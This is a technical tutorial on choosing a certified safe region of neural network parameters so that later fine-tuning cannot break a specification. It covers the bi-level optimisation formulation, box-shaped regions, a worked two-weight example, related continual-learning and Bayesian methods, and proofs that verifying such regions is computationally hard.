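# Choosing a certified safe region of model parameters: the bi-level problem, why it is hard, and how it is relaxed

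## What does it mean to certify a region of model parameters?

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as an image or a sentence, and a long list of numbers called its parameters or weights. We write the network as $f^\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of all $p$ parameters. Training searches for values of $\theta$ that give good outputs. Each possible $\theta$ is a point in a $p$-dimensional parameter space, and changing the parameters moves the network to another point. An update $u$ takes the model from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + u$. The update could come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, or from editing a single weight by hand.

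A change to the model's parameters $\theta$ is acceptable if the model still meets a specification, which is a numerical limit on its behavior. A function $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ scores the model on one example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, and lower scores are better. To meet the specification, the model's average score over the task, $\bar\phi(\theta)$, must be at most a threshold $\delta$. If $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $\bar\phi$ is the error rate, and $\delta = 0.10$ means at most 10% errors. A specification can also limit other behavior, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot fulfils.

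Certifying a region of model parameters means proving that every point in it meets the specification. The proof comes before any update, and it covers every later update that keeps the parameters inside the region, whatever the reason for the update.

### Why updates need a guarantee

Training a network on something new can abruptly destroy abilities it had before. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s, and it persists in current language models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured general abilities before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example prompts with their desired answers. Scores fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. After fine-tuning, the worst of three nutrition models, a version of Qwen3-8B, correctly acknowledged that a query was not about food 10.7%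 of the time, down from 99.6%.

Fine-tuning can also remove safety behaviour, even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training, which gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful prompts, and fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instruction examples. Afterwards, 85.7% of its answers to the harmful prompts were unsafe. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell much less, from 66.5% to 52.5%. Screening the new data helped only partly. When they chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, more than half of the answers were still unsafe. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero, but someone has to notice the damage first. All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how far much larger models share the weakness.

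Testing a model again after each update takes time and money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports what it cost to run AI agents on software benchmarks as of June 2026. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, cost between 715 and 935 dollars for each of three frontier models, and one pass over a benchmark that includes images cost up to 2,270 dollars. A team may need dozens of passes in one development cycle. These sums are small for a large laboratory, so cost alone is a weak argument against retesting there. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) adds two obstacles that money does not always remove. Retesting delays the use of the updated model, and the data for the old task may no longer be accessible.

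Regulators are also interested in advance assurance. Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can include a plan in its original submission that describes intended modifications, how they will be validated, and their expected impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker does not need to file a new submission for each modification. A proof that covered every permitted update would be stronger evidence than such a plan usually contains.

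Continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, offers many ways to reduce forgetting. A well-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the square of each parameter's distance from its old value and is weighted by how much that parameter mattered to the old task. This often reduces forgetting, but Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SAFEADAPT* that a strong enough training signal from the new task can outweigh the penalty and push the parameters arbitrarily far. Guo and colleagues found a similar limit with LoRA, a method that confines updates to a small number of directions in parameter space. For the model described above, LoRA held the unsafe rate to 24.5% after 100 examples, but the rate was 58.8% after 5,000.

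### Tests, attacks and sound bounds

A test measures the score at one point of parameter space, but a region contains infinitely many points, so testing them one at a time can never cover it. To certify a region $T$, we need to consider its worst case, the largest value of $\bar\phi$ in $T$. We can approach that value from below or from above.

One is to search for bad points. An attack, in the sense that the field gives the word, is a search procedure that moves step by step in whatever direction makes the score worse. Any bad point it finds is real, so an attack can show that a region is unsafe. If it finds none, little follows, since a better search might have succeeded. The other way is to compute a sound bound, a number that is never better than the true worst case. For a score where lower is better, the three quantities always stand in this order:

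$$\text{worst score found by search} \;\le\; \max_{\theta' \in T} \bar\phi(\theta') \;\le\; \text{sound bound}.$$

Suppose the threshold is an error rate of 10%. A sound upper bound of 9% proves the region safe, even if the exact worst case is unknown. If a search finds a point with 11% errors, the region is unsafe. If the worst point the search finds has 7% errors and the bound is 14%, we can't tell whether the region is safe, because the bound may be loose.

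A sound check can reject a safe region but never accept an unsafe one. Anisimov and colleagues use such a check in reinforcement learning, where the model, called a policy, gives each possible action a probability and takes the most likely one. Suppose $k$ of the actions in some state are safe. If their probabilities add up to more than $k/(k+1)$, the most likely action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(k+1)$ and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. The policy can still act safely when the total is below this threshold. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 and two unsafe ones have 0.20 each, the policy takes a safe action, but the safe total is only 0.60, less than the required two thirds.

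A sound bound also differs from an estimate that has performed well in tests. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, made small trial changes to a model's parameters along a reference training run and used the model's responses to compute a limit on the probability that a new run would make it forget a given fact. A simplified version of the limit failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. The complete version, which allows for changes in the model's responses during the run, held in all of them. This is good evidence but not proof about the model itself, because the mathematics applies to a linear approximation of the model, and the assumption that links the two is unverified.

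### Regions of inputs and regions of parameters

Worst-case checks of this sort came into machine learning mainly through a different problem. An image classifier can fail when someone changes the pixels of a picture by amounts too small to see. Certified training tries to produce classifiers for which a proof can exclude such failures. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write the underlying problem, which Madry and colleagues posed in 2018, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

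$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L\big(f^\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong an output is, and $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs that differ from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data distribution $D$. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer minimisation looks for parameters that keep the average loss low under these changes.

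Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Adversarial training estimates it with an attack, which understates the worst case, so the resulting networks resist known attacks but have no guarantee against stronger ones. Certified training uses a sound upper bound, which overstates the worst case. This produces networks that are easier to verify, but Kaulen and colleagues note that they generally perform far worse on unaltered inputs.

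The problem of certifying a parameter region exchanges the roles. In certified training somebody fixes the region, by choosing $\epsilon$, and the parameters are the unknown. Here the trained parameters $\theta$ are given, the data stay as they are, and the unknown is a region $T$ around $\theta$. The inner maximisation now runs over parameters:

$$\max_{\theta' \in T} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta,$$

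with $P$ the distribution of the task that the model must not forget. The maximum has also changed places with the average. In certified training each picture has its own worst change, whereas here a single parameter vector has to serve for all examples at once, because an updated model is one model.

Earlier work in continual learning had already moved from single points to regions of parameters. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) gave each weight an interval of permitted values and trained the network so that every choice of weights within the intervals performed well. The intervals could only shrink with each new task, so the weights for a later task always lay inside the region that was good for the earlier ones. Their method, InterContiNet, is designed to find a region that works, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues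 look for the largest one and treat choosing it as a separate problem from training the model.

### From a certified region to a safe update

*Provably Safe Model Updates* defines its goal without mentioning regions. Call any procedure that takes the current parameters and a new dataset $D'$ and returns an update $M(\theta, D')$ an update mechanism. Ordinary gradient descent is one, and so is every common method of fine-tuning. The mechanism is $\delta$-safe if

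$$\forall D', \quad \mathbb{E}_{P(X,Y)}\big[\phi\big(\theta + M(\theta, D'), x, y\big)\big] \le \delta.$$

The most important part of the definition is that the specification must hold for all $D'$, even if the new data is biased, mislabelled, or chosen by an adversary to do harm. The definition does not require good performance on the new task, and it hardly could, since $D'$ might contain nothing worth learning. The original $\theta$ must itself meet the specification, because $D'$ could be empty, in which case the model stays at $\theta$.

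A certified region turns any existing training method into a safe mechanism. First, a developer trains a model that meets the specification and certifies a region $T$ that contains its parameters. Later someone runs whatever training they like on whatever data they like, and this proposes new parameters $\hat\theta$. If $\hat\theta$ lies in $T$, it can stand. If it lies outside, projection replaces it with the nearest point of the region:

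$$\Pi_T(\hat\theta) = \arg\min_{\theta^* \in T} \lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert .$$

The projected parameters are in $T$, and the proof covers everything in $T$. The argument doesn't use the new data or the details of the training method. A projection that only approximates the nearest point is just as safe as long as it ends inside $T$, though it may lose some of what training gained.

How easy it is to project onto a region depends on its shape. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each parameter its own interval from $\theta_i^L$ to $\theta_i^U$. Projecting onto a box means clipping each parameter to its interval, so a value above the interval moves to the upper end, a value below it moves to the lower end, and a value inside it doesn't change. If the interval for some weight runs from 0.75 to 0.90 and a training step would set the weight to 1.02, clipping sets it to 0.90. Anisimov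 and colleagues clip after every gradient step rather than once at the end, so that each intermediate model is also safe. Clipping this often also lets training keep improving the parameters that still have room to move.

A box cannot represent dependence between parameters. Suppose a toy model's behaviour depends only on the sum of two weights, and the specification holds as long as this sum stays within 0.1 of its trained value. A box with equal room for both weights can let each move by only 0.05, because both might move in the same direction. Yet one weight could rise by 1 without violating the specification if the other fell by 1. A zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map, can include such moves because it can be a long, thin strip along the direction in which the sum stays constant. Projecting onto a zonotope takes more computation, however, because it means solving a small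 optimisation problem, while projecting onto a box only requires comparing each parameter with its bounds.

One mechanism satisfies the definition with no effort at all. It ignores the new data and returns a zero update, and as long as the original model meets the specification, it is perfectly safe. In terms of regions, this is the case where $T$ contains the single point $\theta$. The certificate is valid and the model can never change. Safety therefore cannot be the only criterion for a region; there has to be room to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give a simple reason for wanting more room. If one region $T$ lies wholly inside another region $T^*$, then for any new task with loss $\mathcal{L}$,

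$$\min_{\theta' \in T^*} \mathcal{L}(\theta', D') \;\le\; \min_{\theta' \in T} \mathcal{L}(\theta', D').$$

The best model in the larger region is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, because the larger region contains every model in the smaller one.

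## How is the problem of choosing the region set up?

If more room is better, the natural goal is the largest region for which a proof exists. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turn this goal into an optimisation problem. They define a locally invariant domain, or LID, as a connected set $T$ of parameter values that contains the trained parameters $\theta$ and in which every point meets the specification. Connected means that the set is in one piece. A maximal LID is a solution of

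$$\max_{T}\; |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in T,\quad T \text{ connected},\quad \max_{\theta' \in T}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta .$$

Here $|T|$ is some measure of size, usually volume.

If $T$ can have any shape, the solution is the set of all parameter values that meet the specification, restricted to the connected piece that contains $\theta$. Every LID lies inside this piece, and the piece is itself a LID, so no LID can be larger. But for a real network the piece is hard to describe, because it has an irregular boundary in thousands or billions of dimensions. A developer needs a region that fits in memory and allows projection.

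Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore change the problem in two ways. They only consider regions $T(\alpha)$ from a family that a list of numbers $\alpha$ describes, and they replace the expected score by $\hat\phi(\theta')$, the model's average score on $N$ examples:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; |T(\alpha)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta' \in T(\alpha)} \hat\phi(\theta') \le \delta .$$

For a box, $\alpha$ consists of the lower and upper ends of each parameter's interval, which is $2p$ numbers for a network with $p$ parameters.

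Restricting the region to a box makes it smaller but no less safe. Averaging over a sample can make the region less safe, because the sample may be easier than the task, so the threshold on the sample has to be stricter than $\delta$. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is the accepted probability that the sample average is too optimistic by more than this margin. With 1,000 examples and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.039, so a 10% limit on the error rate becomes a limit of about 6.1% on the sample. The inequality assumes that the examples are independent and had no influence on whatever they test, so examples that helped to shape a region can't also be used to certify it.

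### A network with two weights

The following network is small enough to solve by hand:

$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Its trained weights are $(1, 1)$. The task has a single input, $x = 1$, on which the trained network outputs 1. The specification requires an output of at least 0.5, so we can take $\phi = 1 - f(1)$ as the score and $\delta = 0.5$ as the threshold. Both weights must stay between 0 and 2.

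In this range the output is simply $w_1 w_2$. The safe set is the part of the square $[0,2]^2$ on or above the curve $w_1 w_2 = 0.5$, which runs from $(0.25, 2)$ to $(2, 0.25)$. Its area is

$$\int_{0.25}^{2} \Big(2 - \frac{0.5}{w_1}\Big)\, dw_1 = 3.5 - 0.5 \ln 8 \approx 2.46 .$$

The set is in one piece and contains $(1,1)$, so it is the maximal LID.

Now suppose that only boxes $[a_1, b_1] \times [a_2, b_2]$ are available. The output grows with both weights, so the worst point of any box is its lower left corner, where the score is $1 - a_1 a_2$. That solves the inner problem, and the outer problem becomes

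$$\max\; (b_1 - a_1)(b_2 - a_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1 a_2 \ge 0.5, \quad 0 \le a_i \le 1 \le b_i \le 2 .$$

The upper ends don't appear in the safety constraint, so both are set to 2. The lower ends involve a trade-off, since lowering $a_1$ widens the box in one direction but raises the smallest allowed $a_2$, which narrows it in the other. When $a_1 a_2 = 0.5$, the area is $(2 - a_1)(2 - a_2) = 4.5 - 2(a_1 + a_2)$. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best choice is $a_1 = a_2 = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$. The largest box is $[0.707, 2]^2$, with an area of about 1.67, or 68% of the safe set.

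A box centred on the trained weights must be much smaller. If its half-widths are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the constraint is $(1 - r_1)(1 - r_2) \ge 0.5$, and the area is largest when $r_1 = r_2 \approx 0.293$. That area is about 0.34, or 14% of the safe set. Raising a weight is safe in this network, but a centred box can only extend upwards as far as it extends downwards.

Without the upper limit of 2, $[0.707, b]^2$ would be safe for every $b$, so there would be no largest box. The centred box would stay the same because it never reaches the limit. For real classifiers, the set of parameters that meet an accuracy requirement is also unbounded, because multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted class. Whether boxes inside this set can grow without limit depends on how the set lies relative to the axes. In an example run by Elmecker-Plakolm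 and colleagues, the region was still growing after 1,000 steps of optimisation, which could be because there is no maximum or because convergence is slow.

The example also shows the effect of requiring a LID to be connected. Without the ReLU, and with negative weights allowed, the output would be $w_1 w_2$ for negative weights too, so $(-1,-1)$ would work as well as $(1,1)$. The safe set would then have two separate pieces, and only the one around $(1,1)$ would count as a LID. The safety proof holds without this requirement, because projecting onto any set of acceptable points gives an acceptable model. The requirement makes no difference for a single box, which is always connected.

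### What the outer problem needs from the inner one

The general problem is called bi-level because one optimisation sits inside the constraint of another. The outer variable is $\alpha$, which fixes the region. The inner variable is $\theta'$, which ranges over the region in search of the worst score. A single number links them, the optimal value of the inner problem:

$$v(\alpha) = \max_{\theta' \in T(\alpha)} \hat\phi(\theta'),$$

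and the constraint that joins the two levels is $v(\alpha) \le \delta$. Even finding out whether a proposed region is admissible requires solving a maximisation problem, as Diehl, Houska and colleagues note in *A lifting method for generalized semi-infinite programs* for the wider class to which this problem belongs.

In many bi-level problems in machine learning, the outer problem needs more than the inner problem's optimal value. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) lists hyperparameter optimisation among them. The inner problem trains a model's weights, and the outer problem adjusts settings, such as the strength of a penalty, so that the trained model does well on validation data. The outer problem needs the trained weights because the validation loss cannot be calculated from the training loss alone.

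In the region problem, two bad points with the same score have the same effect on the constraint, so it doesn't matter which of them the inner search finds. Stein and Still (2000), in *On generalized semi-infinite optimization and bilevel optimization*, trace this to a special feature of such problems, which is that the inner level optimises the same function that the outer level constrains. In a general bi-level problem, the standard optimality conditions include the rate at which each coordinate of the inner solution moves as each outer variable changes. For a box around a million parameters, these rates would form a table of two million by one million numbers. Stein and Still show that the rates cancel in the special case, provided that the worst points are isolated and well behaved, which saves a lot of computation. A method that needs only $v(\alpha)$ can also work with a bound on it,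 which makes the later relaxations possible.

The region $T(\alpha)$ must contain $\theta$, so it is never empty. An empty region would pass any check because it contains no bad points, but the inner problem would then have no solution.

### One constraint for every point of the region

We can also write the safety constraint without a maximum, as one inequality for each point:

$$\hat\phi(\theta') \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T(\alpha).$$

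The problem now has finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints, so it is semi-infinite. Hu, Nie and Zhong (2025), in *A global approach for generalized semi-infinte programs with polyhedral parameter sets*, distinguish standard semi-infinite problems, where the set of points that index the constraints is fixed, from generalised ones, where that set changes with the unknowns. Choosing a region is a generalised problem because $\alpha$ determines which points have to satisfy the inequality.

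Problems of this form also arise outside machine learning. Hu and colleagues treat gemstone cutting, and *Polynomial Optimization Relaxations for Generalized Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) includes the task of finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a given shape. The safe set corresponds to the rough stone, and the certified region to the cut gem. Stein and Still describe how the fitted body grows until it touches the boundary, often at several points at once, and how these contact points are the solutions of the inner problem. In the two-weight example, the best box touches the curve at one point, the box's corner $(0.707, 0.707)$.

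The exchange method, a classical technique, can fail when the index set changes with the solution. The method starts with few constraints, solves the problem, looks for a point where the solution violates the specification, adds the constraint for that point, and repeats. In a standard problem the added constraint is always valid, because every acceptable solution has to satisfy it. In a generalised problem the point may not belong to the index set of the true optimum, so the added constraint may exclude that optimum.

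In the two-weight example, suppose the current candidate is the box $[0.5, 2] \times [0.8, 2]$. Its worst point is $(0.5, 0.8)$, where the output is 0.4. The constraint for that point would require the output there to be at least 0.5, which no choice of box can achieve, because the output at $(0.5, 0.8)$ does not depend on the box. Adding the constraint would therefore make the whole problem unsolvable, although the correct response is to choose a box that excludes the point.

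A change of variables avoids this. Let $c$ be the centre of the box and $r$ the list of its half-widths. Each point of the box is then

$$\theta' = c + r \odot u, \qquad u \in [-1, 1]^p ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The vector $u$ gives a relative position, so $u = (-1, -1)$ is the lower left corner of any box with two parameters. The constraint becomes

$$\hat\phi(c + r \odot u) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } u \in [-1,1]^p .$$

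The substitution moves the unknowns from the index set into the function. The index set is now a fixed cube, so the problem is a standard semi-infinite one. For a given box, the substitution only shifts and stretches the coordinates, so searching the cube for the worst point is no harder than searching the box. A zonotope works the same way, with $\theta' = c + Gu$ for a matrix $G$.

In the new variables, the worst point of the candidate box is $u = (-1,-1)$. We therefore add the constraint $(c_1 - r_1)(c_2 - r_2) \ge 0.5$, which requires the lower left corner of the chosen box to be safe. Every safe box satisfies this constraint, but the candidate does not. Solving the problem with this one constraint gives the exact answer, $[0.707, 2]^2$. In a large network no single corner is always the worst, so one constraint will not be enough.

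Hu and colleagues use the term "feasible extension" for a rule that takes a point where the constraint fails and moves it with the index set as the set changes. *Polynomial Optimization Relaxations for Generalized Semi-Infinite Programs* applies one to a ball whose centre and radius both depend on the unknowns, shifting and rescaling the point with the ball. That example, with five unknowns and a five-dimensional index set, took four rounds and about two seconds. Certifying a network is harder, partly because it has many more parameters. The exchange method's candidates also satisfy only some of the constraints until the last round, so stopping early leaves a region without a proof.

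### Two earlier ways of posing the choice

InterContiNet, the method that trains a network within shrinking weight intervals, swaps the objective and the constraint. Instead of looking for the largest region that is safe enough, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* looks for the safest region that is large enough. If $\ell_{j+1}$ is the loss on task $j+1$ and $\Theta_j$ is the region left by the previous task, the printed formula is

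$$\Theta_{j+1} = \arg\min_{\Theta}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta_j} \ell_{j+1}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Theta\| > C_{j+1}, \quad \Theta \subseteq \Theta_j ,$$

where $C_{j+1}$ is the required size. Taken literally, this formula cannot select anything. The previous region $\Theta_j$ is already fixed, so the inner maximum is the same number for every candidate $\Theta$. The inner maximum should run over the new region, $\theta \in \Theta$. The rest of the paper agrees with this reading: it derives a bound on the worst loss in $\Theta$, and training lowers that bound by adjusting the new intervals.

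A theorem in the same paper contains a related error. It states that an old task's maximum loss over a later, smaller region is at least as large as its maximum loss over the earlier region that contains it. The inequality should be reversed. Neither error affects the guarantee, which only requires that each new region lie inside the old one.

With the formula corrected, the two ways of posing the problem are closely related, but they require the user to know different things in advance. In the two-weight example, the safest box that contains $(1,1)$ and has an area of 2 is $[0.586, 2]^2$. The output there can fall to 0.34, so the box fails the specification. With an area of 1, the safest such box is $[1, 2]^2$. The output there never falls below 1, which is better than the specification requires, but the box has 40% less area than the largest safe one. Only a required area of 1.67 gives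 the box found earlier, and the user wouldn't know that number before solving the problem. When the requirement is about behaviour, it is easier to fix $\delta$ and let it determine the size.

InterContiNet's training procedure does something similar, but without ever setting $C_{j+1}$. After training the weights on a task, it starts with the widest intervals that fit inside the old ones and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy passes a chosen fraction of the accuracy the network has reached. For example, if the network has reached 95.3% accuracy and the fraction is 95%, the guaranteed level is about 90.5%. Shrinking stops at the first region that qualifies, which may not be the largest.

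To keep the new intervals inside the old ones, InterContiNet also uses a change of variables. An old interval has centre $W^*$ and radius $\varepsilon^*$, and the new centre and radius are

$$W = W^* + \tanh(\mu)\,\varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon = \sigma(\nu)\cdot\min\big(W^* + \varepsilon^* - W,\;\; W - W^* + \varepsilon^*\big).$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\nu$ can take any real values. Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the new centre stays in the old interval, and since the sigmoid function $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, the new radius never exceeds the distance to the nearer end. The drawback is that every interval is centred on its trained weight. If the old interval is $[0.75, 0.90]$ and training moves the weight to 0.87, the new interval can be at most $[0.84, 0.90]$. Later tasks can't use the values between 0.75 and 0.84, even if they were harmless.

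Research on Bayesian neural networks arrived at certified weight regions from another direction. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of one trained value for each. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked how likely it is that a network drawn from the posterior behaves safely on a whole set $X$ of inputs, such as all small alterations of one picture. They defined the maximal safe set of weights as

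$$H = \{\, w : f^w(x) \in S \text{ for all } x \in X \,\},$$

where $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The probability they wanted is the posterior probability of $H$. The specification is stricter than the one for a LID, since it must hold for every input in $X$ and not just on average. But $H$ need not be connected, and there is no single trained point that it has to contain.

Since computing $H$ exactly is infeasible in general, the method covers part of it with boxes. It draws a weight vector $w_i$ from the posterior, forms a box around it, and keeps the box if a sound bound shows that all the weights in it are safe. If the boxes $H_1, \dots, H_M$ don't overlap, their probabilities add up to a lower bound on the probability of $H$. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, added an upper bound by collecting boxes $K_1,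 \dots, K_L$ in which every network is unsafe:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(H_i) \;\le\; P(H) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{L} P(K_i).$$

Each box extends a fixed margin $\gamma$ on either side of its sampled weights, so the method has an inner problem, checking a box, but no outer problem that adjusts the widths.

Measuring size by probability and joining several boxes both change the result in the two-weight example. Let the weights be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. We can add two boxes, $[1, 2] \times [0.5, 0.707]$ and its mirror image $[0.5, 0.707] \times [1, 2]$, to the largest one. Both are safe because the product of the weights is at least 0.5 throughout, and each meets the largest box only along an edge.

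| Region | Area | Share of safe area | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole safe set | 2.46 | 100% | 97% |
| Three boxes | 2.09 | 85% | 93% |
| Largest box | 1.67 | 68% | 86% |
| Largest centred box | 0.34 | 14% | 73% |

The largest box has almost five times the area of the centred one but only about 1.2 times the probability, because most of the extra area lies far from $(1,1)$, where probability is low. Probability can never exceed 1, so this measure of size stays finite even without a limit on the weights. But it depends on a distribution that describes which weights fit the old data, and an update for a new task may need weights that are unlikely under that distribution. Joining boxes recovers a good part of what a single box leaves out, and projection stays simple because it only requires clipping the proposed parameters to each box and keeping the nearest result.

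## Why is it hard to check a whole region of parameters?

Suppose the region $T$ is already chosen, so that only the inner problem is left. To prove $T$ unsafe, it is enough to run the model at one bad point and compute its score, but proving $T$ safe requires showing that every point in it is good.

In complexity theory, a problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such proofs, and the hardest of these are coNP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers expect that none exists. Most also expect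 that coNP-complete problems lack short proofs for some "yes" answers. For a problem like ours, this would mean that some safe regions have no short certificate.

### What we know about regions of inputs

Most of the hardness results concern a fixed network and a region of inputs. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended this to attacks on classifiers, proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each coordinate of an input by at most $\epsilon$ can alter the predicted class. Proving that no such change exists is therefore coNP-complete. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that maximising the loss over a box of inputs is NP-hard.

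The proofs work because a ReLU network can compute a logical formula. Take a formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses, where each clause joins three terms by "or", for example "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Deciding whether some assignment makes all the clauses true is a classic NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT. A construction by Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns the formula into a network with one input $z_a$ for each variable $a$:

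- The term "$a$" becomes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a - \tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a - 1)$. This is 0 for $z_a \le \tfrac12$, rises to 1 at $z_a = 1$ and stays there. The term "not $a$" is the mirror image, which is 1 at $z_a = 0$ and falls to 0 at $z_a = \tfrac12$.
- A clause adds up its three terms and cuts the sum off at 1, by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ for the sum $s$.
- The output $M$ adds up the clauses.

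If every input is 0 or 1, $M$ is the number of true clauses. For inputs in between, a term can be positive only if it is true after we round each input to 0 or 1, so $M$ never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies. The largest possible output is therefore $m$ if the formula can be satisfied, and at most $m-1$ if it can't. The network has only $4n + 2m + 1$ units besides its inputs, so a fast method for finding the largest output would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

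*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with four units per layer, and even when the check may ignore violations smaller than a fixed amount.

These are worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi point out that the proofs can use any network, however unlikely it is to arise in practice. For small networks trained on two standard image datasets, they compared a pool of seven heuristic attacks with exact solutions. On average, the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest misclassified input by only 2.04% to 4.65%. A search can therefore come close to the true distance, but knowing how close requires the exact solution. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that adding a little noise to the weights, which could help if the hard networks were finely tuned, is not a general remedy. Under a standard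 assumption about randomised algorithms, no verifier that is always right can be fast on average over the noise.

### From inputs to parameters

The construction carries over to parameters with one change. The network now has a single input that always equals 1, and $n$ new weights $w_a$ connect it to the units that used to be inputs. Each of these units has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_a \cdot 1) = w_a$ for $w_a$ between 0 and 1. The region is the box in which every $w_a$ runs from 0 to 1 and all other weights stay fixed. The trained value of every $w_a$ is $\tfrac12$, which makes all the terms and the output 0. The specification requires the output to stay below $m - \tfrac12$.

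The trained model meets this specification by a wide margin. The box is safe exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied, so proving a box of parameters safe is coNP-hard, even for a single example. The problem remains hard if the other weights can vary a little, because the two possible answers, $m$ and at most $m-1$, differ by at least 1. It also remains hard with narrower intervals for the $w_a$, because larger weights in the next layer can scale the differences back up.

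Wurm proves a stronger result about a class of problems called $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the existential theory of the reals. Problems in this class amount to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) explains membership by the kind of proof allowed. In NP a proof is a finite string of symbols, while in $\exists\mathbb{R}$ it can include real numbers, which an idealised computer handles exactly. Every problem in NP is also in $\exists\mathbb{R}$, and researchers generally believe that $\exists\mathbb{R}$ is larger.

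Wurm starts from a known $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete problem, which is to find numbers between $\tfrac12$ and 2 that satisfy equations of only two forms, $\xi_a + \xi_b = \xi_c$ and $\xi_a \xi_b = 1$. Even two such equations can force an irrational solution. For example, $\xi_1 + \xi_1 = \xi_2$ and $\xi_1 \xi_2 = 1$ together give $\xi_1 = \sqrt{0.5}$, which no finite decimal expresses. In the network, each unknown is a weight that acts on a constant input of 1. Sums of unknowns are easy to form, and applying a second weight to the output of the first gives their product. Finding weights in a box that produce a prescribed output is then $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, and certifying that a ReLU network has no bad weights in a box is complete for the complementary class, $\forall\mathbb{R}$.

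The first of these results holds even for networks without ReLUs, whose units only add and multiply. When the weights of such a network are fixed, the usual questions about regions of inputs are linear programs, which can be solved quickly. Making the weights uncertain is enough to make the problem $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete. It stays $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even when the intervals shrink as the network grows, in proportion to any fixed power of $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. A developer therefore can't avoid the worst case just by asking for a small region.

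In practice, a model stores its weights with a fixed number of bits, so a bad set of weights is a finite string that a computer can check. The search for one is therefore in NP after all, though it is still NP-hard. Wurm's proof also requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do, because it relies on both a weight's own value and its product with another weight. Whether the result holds without this sharing is the first open problem on Wurm's list.

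### Products of unknowns

To find the exact worst case, we can write the network as a list of constraints and pass it to a solver. For the two-weight network of the previous section, with an input $x$, the constraints are

$$a = w_1 x, \qquad h = \max(0, a), \qquad o = w_2 h .$$

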